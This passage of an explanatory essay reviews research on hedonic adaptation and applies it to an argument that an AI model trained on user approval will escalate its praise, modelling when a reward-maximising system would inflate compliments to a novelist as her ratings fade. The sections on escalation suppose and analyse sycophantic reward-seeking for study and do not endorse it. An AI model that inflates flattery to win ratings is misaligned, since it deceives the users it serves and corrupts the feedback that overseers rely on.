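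The two dance videos are the best evidence that interruptions work by preventing a decline. From six videos in a pretest, the researchers chose the one whose ratings fell most steeply and the one whose ratings fell least. Adverts made a large difference to the first and no reliable difference to the second. The duck documentary also fits this explanation. People who watched it straight through liked the second half less than the first (3.53 against 4.06), while people who saw it with adverts rated the two halves about the same.

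A separate group of 74 students read a description of the sitcom study and wrongly predicted that the adverts would make the episode worse.

The remaining study suggests that interruptions don't help everyone. People aged 35 and under enjoyed the sword fight more with adverts, but older people liked it better without them. Nelson and colleagues had expected this because older people seek less stimulation and so might adapt less. However, the difference in enjoyment between the age groups was only marginally significant.

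Each of these studies provides only modest statistical evidence. Most of the important p-values lie between 0.01 and 0.07. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if interruptions had no effect. Results this close to the usual threshold of 0.05 can shrink or disappear when other researchers repeat a study. The general finding is more believable than any single result in the table because several research programmes found it using several kinds of interruption.

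### Variety

Researchers have studied variety most thoroughly with food. In the usual method, people taste and rate several foods, eat one until they want to stop, and then taste and rate them all again. Their liking falls much more for the food they ate than for the others. Variety also increases how much people eat. In one experiment, they ate over 40 per cent more at a four-course meal when each course was a different food.

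The change can be as trivial as a different colour. Redden reports that people who ate M&M's of one colour tired of that colour more than of the others, although all the colours taste the same. Lloyd and colleagues describe how therapists who use rewards in treatment have learned from experience to offer a menu of them, because varying the reward keeps up the behaviour they want to encourage.

But variety has drawbacks. Someone who is bored with their favourite restaurant has to go to one they like less. People also overestimate how much variety they will want. In the second experiment by Galak and colleagues, 70 students listened to ten pieces of classical music. With two-minute gaps between pieces, students who chose the whole playlist in advance picked more variety than those who chose one piece at a time, and they enjoyed the music less. With no gaps, students who chose in advance were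 no worse than the others at judging how much variety they wanted.

Greater difference isn't always better. Lasaleta and Redden argue in *When promoting similarity slows satiation* that people stop thinking of very different things as parts of one experience. Drawing attention to what such things have in common can then slow the decline in enjoyment.

### Strength

The evidence on strength is thinner and mixed. Redden lists greater strength among the factors that speed up satiation, and reports that people tire faster of foods with a strong sweet or savoury taste. But he acknowledges that classic research on habituation found the opposite, a slower decline for stronger stimuli. One of his own examples also seems to fit that research, if calories count as strength. Over five meals, people's liking for spaghetti bolognese fell more with a lower-calorie version than with the regular one. These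 experiments don't settle whether a stronger output would hold a person's interest for longer or lose it sooner.

### When repetition increases enjoyment

Repeated exposure can also make people like something more. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, after work by Robert Zajonc in 1968, and it mostly concerns things that are unfamiliar at first, like the faces and Pakistani folk music that Frederick and Loewenstein mention. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell, people who ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week expected to like it less over time, but came to like it more. But Redden thinks that nearly everyone tires of nearly every experience if they repeat it enough. Liking for something new may therefore rise before it falls, while liking for a favourite song has already risen.

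Complexity probably also matters. Redden expects complicated music to wear out more slowly than simple music, though he notes that few researchers have tested this. O'Brien (2019) offers some support in seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first three, everyone visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some people then repeated the experience, while others predicted how they would react to repeating it. People enjoyed the repeat more than others predicted, even when their enjoyment had declined since the first time. They may have noticed details they had missed before, and familiarity may be pleasant in itself.

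Some pleasures fade slowly even though nothing about them changes. In *People Are Slow to Adapt to the Warm Glow of Giving*, Ed O'Brien and Samantha Kassirer compared the happiness of giving with that of getting. In their first experiment, 96 students received $5 a day for five days and had to spend it on the same thing every day, either for themselves or for someone else. Happiness declined among those who spent the money on themselves but did not decline significantly among the givers. With only about 50 people in each group, however, the researchers could easily have missed a small decline.

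In the second experiment, 502 participants won five cents in each of ten rounds of a word game. Happiness declined about half as fast among those who gave their winnings to charity as among those who kept them. In Chicago Booth's *The joy of giving lasts longer than the joy of getting*, O'Brien and Kassirer suggest that people who receive money compare each payment with the last, while givers focus on the act of giving. The user of an assistant is usually receiving something, so the faster decline is probably more relevant.

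### What this means for the escalation argument

Premise 1, that people's reactions to the same output fade, is often but not always true. People are most likely to tire of an assistant's compliments when the compliments are simple, familiar, close together and obviously repetitive. They may stay interested in answers that are rich, unfamiliar or spaced out over time, and may even come to like them more.

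Premise 3 says that stronger or newer outputs restore the reaction, and the evidence supports newer outputs better than stronger ones. None of the experiments described here let a pleasure fade and then offered people a stronger version of it. Pauses, interruptions and small changes often kept enjoyment up without making the pleasure stronger. The novelist who no longer clicks when an assistant calls her chapter "strong" might click again at "extraordinary", but she might also click at a comment on her dialogue, or at "strong" after a week away from the book.

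## What adapts: the feeling, the expectation or the use of the scale?

In the experiments on songs, films and snacks, people rated their enjoyment with a number. At least four processes can lower that number, so a falling rating doesn't prove that the pleasure has faded.

Imagine that the novelist from the first section rates the assistant's comments on each chapter from 0 to 10, where 5 means neither good nor bad. In the first week she gives them a 9. Three months later the assistant writes equally good comments on an equally good chapter, and she gives them a 6.

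One possibility is desensitization, in which her feelings have weakened in general. If her reactions are now a quarter as strong, comments that used to score four points above neutral score only one point above, so a 9 becomes a 6. Bad comments also bother her less, so a 1 becomes a 4.

Alternatively, her standard may have risen. After three months she is used to good comments, and how she feels about each new one depends on how it compares with them. Every comment now scores three points lower, so a mediocre one that used to get a 5 gets a 2. She distinguishes good comments from bad ones as sharply as before.

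She may also have learned to predict the comments. Part of the original 9 came from her surprise, because she had expected platitudes from a machine. The comments still please her, but now she knows roughly what the assistant will write before she reads it. Similar praise for a chapter she thought had failed might still surprise her and get a 9.

Finally, she may be using the scale differently, which this section calls rescaling. Perhaps she has seen a professional editor's notes and now reserves a 9 for comments that make her rewrite a scene. She still enjoys the assistant's comments as much as in the first week, but she now rates the same enjoyment a 6. Rescaling is the only one of the four processes that leaves her feelings unchanged.

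### Dulled feelings and moving standards

Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish desensitization from a moving standard by asking whether people still care about differences. In their example, a prisoner becomes less unhappy as his standard shifts, but he also starts to care more about having a slightly larger cell. A desensitized prisoner would be less unhappy too, but he would hardly care which cell he got. They describe desensitized people as "hardened" or "jaded", and say such people usually have little motivation to change anything.

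Helson originally proposed that the adaptation level is the plain average of everything a person has experienced. That gives a dinner eaten last year as much influence as one eaten last week, so later researchers preferred a formula in which recent experience counts for more:

$$AL_t = a\,X_{t-1} + (1-a)\,AL_{t-1}$$

Here *AL* is the adaptation level, *X* is the amount of the good thing, and *t* is the day. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of adaptation. In the simplest version, a person's feeling is *X* − *AL*, what they get today minus their adaptation level. Frederick and Loewenstein work through a week with *a* set to 0.5. In their example, *X* could be the minutes of attention someone gets from their spouse.

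| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of attention | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptation level | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Feeling | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Five minutes of attention feel good on Tuesday. Twelve minutes on Wednesday raise the standard, so five minutes on Friday feel slightly disappointing. The disappointment fades over the weekend as the standard comes back down.

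Real standards are less regular than this. Judging by their memoirs, some Russian émigrés who lost their wealth when they fled the 1917 revolution felt poor for the rest of their lives, because they kept comparing themselves with their former selves. But a Christmas bonus probably doesn't make January's salary feel smaller, since people don't treat the two as comparable. One person may have several standards at once. Someone whose salary rises from $20,000 to $50,000 and then drops to $40,000 may feel well paid or badly paid, depending on which earlier salary comes to mind. Similarly, a single superb comment might lower the novelist's ratings for months, or she might dismiss it as a fluke.

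The formula also implies that an average experience gives no pleasure. Frederick and Loewenstein reject this, because an average pizza still tastes good. They suggest adding a constant to represent the pleasure an experience gives without any favourable comparison. If the assistant's comments give some of that pleasure, the novelist's rating could fall to 6 and stay there, even after her standard has fully risen to match them.

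### Kahneman's abandoned treadmill

A rising standard might also change people's judgements without changing their feelings. Daniel Kahneman once thought this explained why good circumstances seem to raise life satisfaction so little, and he called the idea the aspiration treadmill, or satisfaction treadmill. *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill* (Kahneman, 2008) traces it to conversations with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. She was convinced that Californians were happier than most other people, although surveys found that they were not especially satisfied with their lives. Her explanation was that Californians are used to a pleasant life and therefore expect more from it.

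If she was right, circumstances should affect people's feelings during the day more than their judgements of their lives. Kahneman's team tested this over several years by asking large samples of women to reconstruct a day in detail and report how they had felt during each episode. The first data compared teachers at top-rated schools with teachers at worse ones. The two groups differed more in their satisfaction with their work than in their feelings while working, but the team was so sure of the hypothesis that they misread the results as confirming it. Income, marriage and education were also more closely related to satisfaction than to feelings, and Kahneman gave up the idea, though he still found it attractive.

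These results agree with the Swedish lottery study, in which money affected life satisfaction more than mood. They are good evidence against the satisfaction treadmill as an account of whole lives. They are weaker evidence about the novelist, because Kahneman's team compared different people's circumstances and didn't track one person repeatedly rating the same kind of thing.

Kahneman also cites a result that counts against complete rescaling. In a Gallup survey of more than 130,000 people in 126 countries, the correlation between people's life satisfaction and their country's GDP was over 0.40, which is very high for social science. If people had fully adjusted the scale to their own country's circumstances, rich and poor countries would have given similar answers. Kahneman concluded that people from Norway to Sierra Leone judge their lives by a common standard of prosperity. People might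 still rescale partially, or when rating something narrower than their whole lives.

### When only the number changes

Psychologists were arguing about rescaling in the 1950s. In 1958 S. S. Stevens objected that some of Helson's evidence for adaptation showed only that words are relative. Someone may call the same weight "very heavy" among light weights and "very light" among heavy ones, but it seems more likely that they changed the label than that the weight feels so different.

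Happiness scales are even more open to interpretation. One person may take 100 to mean the happiest they have ever been, while another takes it to mean the happiest anyone on earth could be. Frederick and Loewenstein imagine a study in which quadriplegic people and a control group both rate their happiness at 80. The two groups might be equally happy, but the quadriplegic people might be comparing themselves with other quadriplegic people, or with their own despair just after the injury. Researchers would then overestimate how far they had adapted. Researchers could make a similar mistake about the novelist, concluding that her pleasure had faded when she had only started to give the same pleasure a lower rating.

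Researchers have tried to get around the problem by measuring bodies and behaviour. In a 1974 experiment by Edward Krupat, people who had already been exposed to a threat rated a situation as less threatening, and their skin conductance, a physical sign of stress, was also lower. In 1995 Dar, Ariely and Frenk asked injured veterans to put a finger in water heated to 48°C. Those with more severe past injuries took longer to call the sensation painful (10.1 seconds against 4.7) and to pull the finger out (58 seconds against 27). The first difference could come from a stricter use of the word "pain", but the second is harder to explain that way. But Frederick and Loewenstein point out that the badly injured veterans may have believed that a person should endure more.

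Sometimes the measures disagree. In one study, people's crying declined sharply over the first year after a spouse's death, but the depression they reported did not fall significantly. In another, prisoners' palms sweated more in more crowded prisons, but the prisoners didn't describe those prisons as more crowded. Such a disagreement may mean that one measure is faulty, or that the two capture different parts of a person's reaction.

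Asking whether something is good or bad, instead of how good it is, may also reduce rescaling. Experiments suggest that context can make a bad thing seem less bad but rarely makes it seem good. People who usually lose more than $50 at cards still don't call a $50 loss a good result. But people can also have different thresholds for calling something good. Frederick and Loewenstein note that a newlywed who says she isn't having a good day may feel better than a chemotherapy patient who says that she is. Rescaling may therefore affect thumbs-up ratings less than scores out of ten, but it can still affect them.

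### The happiness equation

Surprise is the easiest of the four processes to study precisely, because an experimenter can control what people expect. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, proposed an equation for how happy people feel from moment to moment. In this kind of experiment, people repeatedly choose between a safe amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every few rounds they rate how happy they are at that moment. The equation is

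$$\text{Happiness}(t) = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}RPE_j$$

*t* is the current round, and *j* is each round so far. *CR* is the certain reward, the safe amount a person could take instead of gambling. *EV* is the gamble's expected value, or average payout. *RPE* is the reward prediction error, the gamble's actual payout minus its expected value. Terms for the option the person didn't choose are zero. *w*₀ is the person's baseline mood, and the other *w*s measure how strongly each kind of event affects them. The forgetting factor, *γ*, lies between 0 and 1 and makes older rounds count for less. It averaged 0.67 in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, which applied the same equation to a later task.

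The following example uses made-up values to keep the arithmetic simple. Baseline mood is 50 out of 100, the forgetting factor is 0.5, the weights on certain rewards and expected values are both 2, and the weight on prediction errors is 3.

| Round | What happens | Effect of this round | Left over from earlier rounds | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gambles on £10 or nothing, and wins | 2 × 5 + 3 × 5 = 25 | 0 | 75 |
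| 2 | Takes a safe £4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 | 70.5 |
| 3 | Gambles on £10 or nothing, and loses | 2 × 5 − 3 × 5 = −5 | 20.5 × 0.5 = 10.25 | 55.25 |

The £10 win in round 1 adds 25 points. A safe payment of £10 would add only 20, because it would involve no surprise.

Expectations have two opposite effects in the equation. A gamble with a higher expected value is more pleasant to choose, but any given payout then produces a smaller prediction error. With these weights, each extra pound of expected value adds two points through the first effect and subtracts three through the second. A rise in the standard, however, only reduces pleasure.

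The equation has held up well in later tests. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* reports that recent expectations and prediction errors explained people's happiness, but their current earnings did not. The team found the same in 18,420 people who played a smartphone game, according to Rutledge Lab's *An equation to predict happiness*. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed the results in a 2021 preregistered replication, which is listed in FORRT's replication catalogue under *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*.

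In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a version of the equation in three groups of volunteers and one group of patients with mood disorders. It explained about two thirds of the variation in the volunteers' ratings and just under half in the patients'. Prediction errors had a greater weight than expected values in every group. People with more symptoms specific to depression reacted less to prediction errors. This resembles desensitization, which in the equation would be a smaller weight on the same surprise.

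A good fit doesn't rule out rescaling. Researchers often standardize each person's ratings so that someone who uses the whole scale doesn't count for more than someone who stays near the middle. This removes stable differences between people, but not a change in how one person uses the scale during the session. Wang and colleagues added a term to the equation for gradual drift in the ratings, but that drift could come from a change in mood or from people becoming stricter or more lenient. They also ran several extra analyses to address differences in how people use the scale.

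### Learning what to expect

The gambling experiments leave out one part of adaptation, the fading of surprise. Surprise fades only as people learn what is coming, and in these experiments they know from the start that the odds are always even, so the tenth win is as surprising as the first.

In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on races between two cars. The screen showed how many points a winning bet on each car would earn, and this number changed at random in every race. The cars' chances of winning were hidden, so people had to learn them from the results. In the stable task, the better car won 80 per cent of the time throughout. In the volatile task, the two cars swapped chances every 20 races. Each task had 80 races, and people rated their happiness after every three or four.

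People considered both the chance of winning and the size of the reward when they chose a car, but their happiness depended more on whether the car won than on how much it paid. Blain and Rutledge compared two models of the happiness ratings. One used errors in predicting a win, so a win by a car with a 60 per cent chance counted as an error of 0.4. The other used errors in predicting the size of the reward. The first explained 50 per cent of the variation in happiness in the stable task, against 38 per cent for the second. In the volatile task the figures were 44 and 39 per cent.

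Blain and Rutledge think this is because only the chance of winning was worth learning. The payouts were random, so people could learn nothing about the next race from a surprisingly large one. The researchers expect reward size to affect mood in a task where people have to learn it, and it did affect mood in the earlier gambling experiments, so the paper's title is broader than its result.

A simpler explanation is that people like winning and dislike losing, whatever they expected. A model that counted only recent wins and losses explained 57 per cent of the variation in the stable task and 63 per cent in the volatile one. The best model that included expectations, which also included the pleasure of expecting to win, explained 58 and 62 per cent. Blain and Rutledge did find further evidence that expectations matter. If only wins and losses counted, the model's weights on the expected chance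 of winning and on the prediction error would be equal, but the weight on the prediction error was significantly larger in both tasks, especially the stable one. Two other checks supported a role for expectations only in the stable task. The evidence that the size of the reward mattered little is stronger than the evidence that surprise mattered a lot.

If their model is right, adaptation is only partial. Suppose someone starts with even odds and then wins every race. Using the average values from the stable task, the model predicts that her happiness rises over the first five wins to about 1.24 standard deviations above her baseline, because each win adds to the remaining effect of earlier ones. It then falls towards 0.90 as she comes to expect the wins. She loses only about a quarter of the peak because expecting to win is also pleasant. This is an extrapolation, since neither car won every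 race in the experiment.

Prediction can weaken the body's responses as well. Frederick and Loewenstein describe experiments in which Shepard Siegel and colleagues gave rats gradually larger doses of heroin, until they could survive amounts that would have killed them at the start. The rats tolerated the drug only when they got it at the usual time and place, and the same dose in a new location was often fatal. Their adaptation depended on cues that the drug was coming as well as on past exposure.

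Surprise may also add to the pleasure of waiting for something. Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016) propose in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* that people look forward to a reward more keenly after unexpected news that it is coming. They base this on choices by people and animals, which reflect wanting more than liking.

### Why feelings might adapt at all

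The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker offered an evolutionary explanation of hedonic adaptation. According to *Hedonic Capital* (Graham and Oswald, 2006), Rayo and Becker compare it to the eye's adjustment to light, and treat happiness as a measuring rod that adapts to its surroundings. Such a rod is most clearly useful if happiness has a limited range. A thermometer with only ten marks could cover everything from freezing to boiling, but it couldn't distinguish a warm bath from a hot one. If the marks moved to the temperatures that currently mattered, it could show small differences between them. Similarly, a hungry person needs to feel the difference between a poor meal and no meal, while a well-fed person needs to feel the difference between a good meal and a better one.

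This fits Frederick and Loewenstein's suggestion that adaptation keeps people alert to change. Their suggestion explains a moving standard much better than it explains desensitization, because a person who has stopped caring about differences is worse at choosing between them.

Graham and Oswald doubt that adaptation requires people's standards to change. They report that many economists find that explanation unsatisfying, because saying that standards follow circumstances merely restates what needs explaining. In Graham and Oswald's theory, each person has a stock of "hedonic capital", which might include friendships, health, self-esteem and meaningful work. This stock produces emotional energy, which the person can use to feel happy now or invest in rebuilding the stock. After a bad event, people draw on the stock and then gradually rebuild it, so their well-being returns to its usual level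 without any change in their standards. The theory explains recovery from a serious setback better than it explains why people tire of compliments.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether adaptation could help a learner by building it into simulated agents. The agents use reinforcement learning, which means that they learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They move around a small grid in search of food. The designer wants them to reach the food as often as possible, and measures this with an objective reward of 1 at the food, 0 at most other squares and −1 at poison. But each agent learns from a subjective reward, which the designer can set differently:

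$$f = w_1\,r + w_2\,(r - Q) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

In this formula, *r* is the objective reward. *Q* is the agent's current estimate of the action's value, so the second term compares the reward with the agent's expectation. The designer supplies the aspiration level *ρ*, and the third term compares the reward with it. The *w*s set how much each term counts. Dubey and colleagues searched for the best settings for each type of agent and then compared how much objective reward the agents collected.

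| Environment | Objective reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food stays put, agent moves to a random square after each visit | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes corner every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The totals are comparable only within a row, because the agents had different lifespans in each environment.

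Comparing rewards with an aspiration level helps the agents explore because it makes the subjective reward on empty squares negative. Suppose an agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 starts in a corridor of four squares with food at the far end. On the first square, it gets an objective reward of 0 and a subjective reward of −0.95, so it learns to value that square negatively. It still values the unexplored squares at 0, so it moves on. When it reaches the food, the subjective reward is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which is enough to keep it there. An agent that learns only from objective reward gets 0 on every empty square, so it doesn't learn to prefer new squares and finds the food by chance.

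Expectation is most useful when the food moves. An agent that learns only from objective reward comes to value the food's location very highly and keeps going there long after the food has gone. An agent with expectations and aspirations never values the location so highly and gets a strongly negative reward when the food disappears, so it soon looks elsewhere.

Dubey and colleagues treat the subjective reward as a simple stand-in for momentary happiness. By that definition, the agents that collect the most food tend to be moderately unhappy over their lives. But too much dissatisfaction hurts performance. If the aspiration level is too high, the agent attaches very low values to everything it has tried and learns a worse route. On a larger grid, comparison-only agents began to avoid the food itself, because reaching it could send them back to squares they valued very negatively. In a simplified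 version of that environment, lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life solved the problem. An agent whose aspirations are too low is content with empty squares and may never find the food.

These simulations show that adaptation can be useful to a learner, but not that it evolved for this reason. The agents used a simple learning method that explores poorly without help, and the designer could tune their aspirations to each environment.

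Approval training differs from the simulations because the assistant learns while the human judge adapts. In the simulations, the same agent does both, and the objective reward for food stays the same. The novelist's rising standard may help her to find better feedback, but no designer has tuned it to help the assistant learn. If her rating falls from 9 to 6, the assistant may get less reward for comments that are as useful as before. This may push it towards stronger comments or just different ones, depending partly on whether the rating fell because of a change in her feeling, her expectation or her use of the scale.

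### The same 6, for different reasons

The four processes produce the same rating in the novelist's case, but their effects on her ratings would differ if she rated a wider range of comments. They also need different remedies.

| Process | How she rates other comments | What could bring back the 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Desensitization | Good and bad comments get similar ratings | A break, if her sensitivity recovers |
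| Risen standard | All ratings are lower, but the differences remain | Better comments, until her standard catches up, or a period of worse ones |
| Correct prediction | Unexpected comments of the same quality still get high ratings | Comments she doesn't foresee |
| Rescaling | All ratings are lower, but she enjoys the comments as much as before | Clear descriptions of what each point on the scale means |

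Desensitization is the most worrying for her welfare, because she gets less pleasure from good comments and may also stop caring about bad ones. If her standard has risen, she also enjoys the comments less, but she may have become a better judge of writing, in which case the 6 could be more accurate than the original 9. If she has only learned to predict the comments, she has lost some excitement, perhaps because the assistant is reliable. If she has only changed how she uses the scale, she enjoys the comments as much as before, so the lower rating is no reason to change them.

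Rescaling and a higher standard are the hardest to tell apart, because both can lower every rating by the same amount. Asking her whether she enjoyed the comments more in the first week would help only a little, since people remember past feelings poorly. Her behaviour may be more informative. If she still reads every comment as eagerly as she did in the first week, rescaling becomes more likely, although she could want the comments just as much while enjoying them less.

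## When does a fading reaction favour stronger or newer outputs?

The assistant gains from stronger praise only if the extra strength raises the novelist's rating enough to outweigh its drawbacks. A fall in her rating from 9 to 6 doesn't show how large that increase would be, so it doesn't by itself mean that stronger praise is now the better choice.

A small model illustrates the difference. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted it to real users. For now, the assistant can change only how strongly it praises her.

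### One dial and a moving standard

The model uses the same formula as the earlier example of a spouse's attention, but with a slower speed of adaptation (0.2 instead of 0.5). Here *x* is the intensity of the praise, *A* is the novelist's adaptation level, which starts at 0, and *r* is her reaction:

$$r_t = x_t - A_t, \qquad A_{t+1} = A_t + 0.2\,r_t$$

The table compares praise that stays at 10 with praise that rises just enough to hold her reaction at 10.

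| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant praise | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Her reaction | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.12 | 4.10 |
| Praise that holds her reaction at 10 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

With constant praise, her reactions shrink towards zero and never total more than 50. This is because her standard rises by a fifth of each reaction, so her total reaction is always five times the total rise in her standard, and her standard can't rise past 10 if the praise never does. To hold her reaction at 10, the assistant would have to increase its praise by two units every round.

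The length of a round is unspecified because people adapt at very different speeds. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) cites one experiment in which happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points out of 100 over three 15-second viewings, and another in which students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points over three days.

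### The cost of keeping the reaction up

So far, strength has carried no penalty, so the system would use as much as it could from the start, with or without adaptation. In practice, very strong praise can sound false, and developers may penalise exaggeration. Suppose that praise of intensity *x* carries a penalty of 0.05*x*², which is 5 at an intensity of 10 and 20 at an intensity of 20. The system's reward is her reaction minus this penalty.

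Holding her reaction at 10 would take 9.8 off the system's reward in the third round and 12.8 in the fourth, which is more than the reaction adds. A system that maximises its reward therefore has no reason to keep her reaction constant, and a developer who insisted on it would have to keep accepting the loss.

A short-sighted system maximises only the current round's reward. One more unit of praise adds 1 to her reaction, whatever her standard is, and adds about 0.1*x* to the cost, so the two balance at *x* = 10. The system therefore chooses 10 in the first round, when her standard is 0, and still chooses 10 when her standard has almost reached 10 and she hardly reacts. Its reward falls from 5 to almost −5, but its choice stays the same because her higher standard takes the same amount off every option. Weaker praise would reduce the cost, but it would reduce her reaction by more.

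### When adaptation changes the choice

Subtracting the standard is only one way to describe adaptation. Suppose that extra praise has diminishing returns, so that her reaction is

$$r = 1 - e^{-(x - A)}$$

Her reaction is zero when praise just meets her standard, never exceeds 1, and falls very steeply when praise drops below it. Her standard still moves a fifth of the way towards *x* each round, but the short-sighted system now escalates its praise.

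| Round | Her standard | Chosen praise | Her reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 3.52 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 4.22 | 4.93 | 0.51 |
| Eventually | 10 | 10 | 0 |

When she expects nothing, modest praise produces most of the possible reaction, so stronger praise would add little. Once her standard has risen, the same modest praise falls on the steep part of the curve, where slightly stronger praise produces a much larger reaction. The climb is slow, taking about a hundred rounds to pass 9, and by the end the system incurs the full cost of 5 and gets no reaction.

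This result depends heavily on the penalty for disappointing her. Once her standard is 10, praise of 5 would bring a reaction of about −147, when the best possible reaction is +1. A real rating scale is unlikely to count a let-down that heavily. If a disappointed user just doesn't click, her reaction never falls below zero. The system then raises its praise for ten rounds, to about 3.5, and gives none in the eleventh, because any amount would take away more from its reward than it added. Her standard drops during the break, and praise resumes at about 3.3. After that, the system takes a break every third or fourth round and never goes above 3.6.

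Adaptation can also lead the system to praise her less. If her reaction is the ratio *x*/*A*, with *A* starting at 1, a higher standard reduces the effect of each extra unit of praise, much as desensitization would. The short-sighted system's praise starts at 10, drops to 3.57 in the second round and settles near 3.16. Her reaction also fades in this case, from 10 to 1.

A single condition separates these cases. The system raises *x* until the extra reaction from a little more praise, written *r*ₓ, equals the extra cost, *c*′(*x*). Differentiating that equality shows how the choice moves when the standard rises:

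$$\frac{dx}{dA} = \frac{r_{xA}}{c'' - r_{xx}}$$

The denominator is positive wherever the system is at a true maximum, so adaptation causes escalation exactly when *r*ₓ*ₐ*, the effect of a higher standard on the return to extra praise, is positive. This effect is zero with simple subtraction, positive with diminishing returns, and negative with the ratio.

Even if reactions fade and the system is rewarded for them (premises 1 and 2 of the escalation argument), the system may therefore have no incentive to escalate. The experiments on songs, snacks and films don't settle whether adaptation increases the enjoyment people gain from a stronger version. A better test would let people tire of something, offer them a slightly stronger version, and compare their gain in enjoyment with that of people who hadn't tired of the original.

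### A rising standard and a full stomach

Economists have studied the same question in consumers, who get used to good restaurants but also get full. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) combines the two effects in one model. They use "habituation" to mean a rising standard, which follows the same updating rule as the illustration above. They take this part from an earlier model by Wathieu. Satiation is the fullness left over from recent consumption, which wears off with time.

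They borrow their curve for pleasure from prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. With the numbers they chose, a gain of *z* units is worth √*z*, while a loss of *z* units is worth −2.25√*z*. Losses hurt more than equal gains please, but each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before it. From this they calculate how much a person would pay to have one unit of the good instead of none.

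| Level of the standard or of satiation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment as the standard rises, with no satiation | 1 | 1.99 | 2.30 | 2.45 | 2.25 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| Payment as satiation rises, with a standard of zero | 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The pleasure of consuming the unit falls along both rows. Satiation also lowers what the person will pay, so a seller has less reason to offer more to a sated customer. A rising standard at first raises the payment, to more than double, because someone used to having the good would feel its absence as a loss. The payment peaks when the standard is around 0.75 and then declines, because one unit is no longer enough to prevent disappointment, and reducing the disappointment slightly isn't worth much to the person.

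That decline is the most informative part of the table for the escalation argument. In the version of the illustration that escalates, each step below the standard hurts more than the last, and the incentive to offer more keeps growing until the reaction has gone. In Baucells and Sarin's model, each step below the standard hurts less than the last, and the incentive weakens once a person has adapted far enough. Neither model can settle which pattern describes a disappointed user, because that is a question about people. *On the Axiomatization of the Satiation and Habit Formation Utility Models*, by He, Dyer and Butler, shows that many published models of habit and satiation are special cases of one general form. A modeller can therefore easily pick a version that escalates, or one that doesn't, and call either one adaptation.

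### Looking ahead

A short-sighted system ignores the fact that strong praise today raises the standard for tomorrow. Return to the simplest version, in which the reaction is *x* − *A*, and suppose the system now values each round's reward at 95 per cent of the round before. One extra unit of praise still adds 1 to her reaction now. It also lowers her reaction by 0.2 in the next round, 0.16 in the one after, and so on, and these losses add up to about 0.79 after discounting. Only 0.21 of the unit is left to set against the cost, so the best choice is

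$$0.1x = 1 - \frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{1 - 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.21, \qquad x \approx 2.1$$

The system chooses 2.1 in every round. Over infinitely many rounds, its discounted reward is about 4.3, compared with −58 for the short-sighted system that always chooses 10. A system that gave future rewards more weight would praise her even less.

In the version with diminishing returns, a system with the same patience still starts low and climbs, but foresight makes it level off near 2.1 instead of 10.

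The calculation changes if everyone knows when the interaction will end. Nobody has to live with the standard that the last round creates, so the system can be extravagant then, slightly less so in the round before, and so on back to the start. Over ten rounds of the simplest version, the best plan is:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
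| Praise | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 10 |

In this version, a higher standard doesn't raise the return to praise. The crescendo occurs because the system holds back early to have an effect later. An observer who saw only the rising intensities couldn't tell this plan from a short-sighted system escalating to offset a fading reaction, except perhaps by checking whether the rise stops or starts again when the deadline moves.

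Baucells and Sarin find the same pattern for a person spreading a fixed budget over a fixed number of periods. If only the standard adapts, and it starts low enough, the best plan is to consume more each period. If only satiation matters, the best plan is U-shaped, with more consumption in the first and last periods and a constant, lower amount in between. This is because the person starts out unsatiated, and satiation from the last period can't reduce the enjoyment of any later consumption.

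They also work out what happens when people misjudge how they will adapt. In their example, a shopper divides a budget of 100 between a food that satiates and another good that doesn't. With accurate predictions, she spends about 25 on the food. If she assumes she will stay as hungry as she is now, she spends 50 on it and expects a total pleasure of 22.4, but gets 17.0. She buys too much of the good whose pleasure fades, yet her total is only about 7% below the 18.2 she would have got with accurate predictions.

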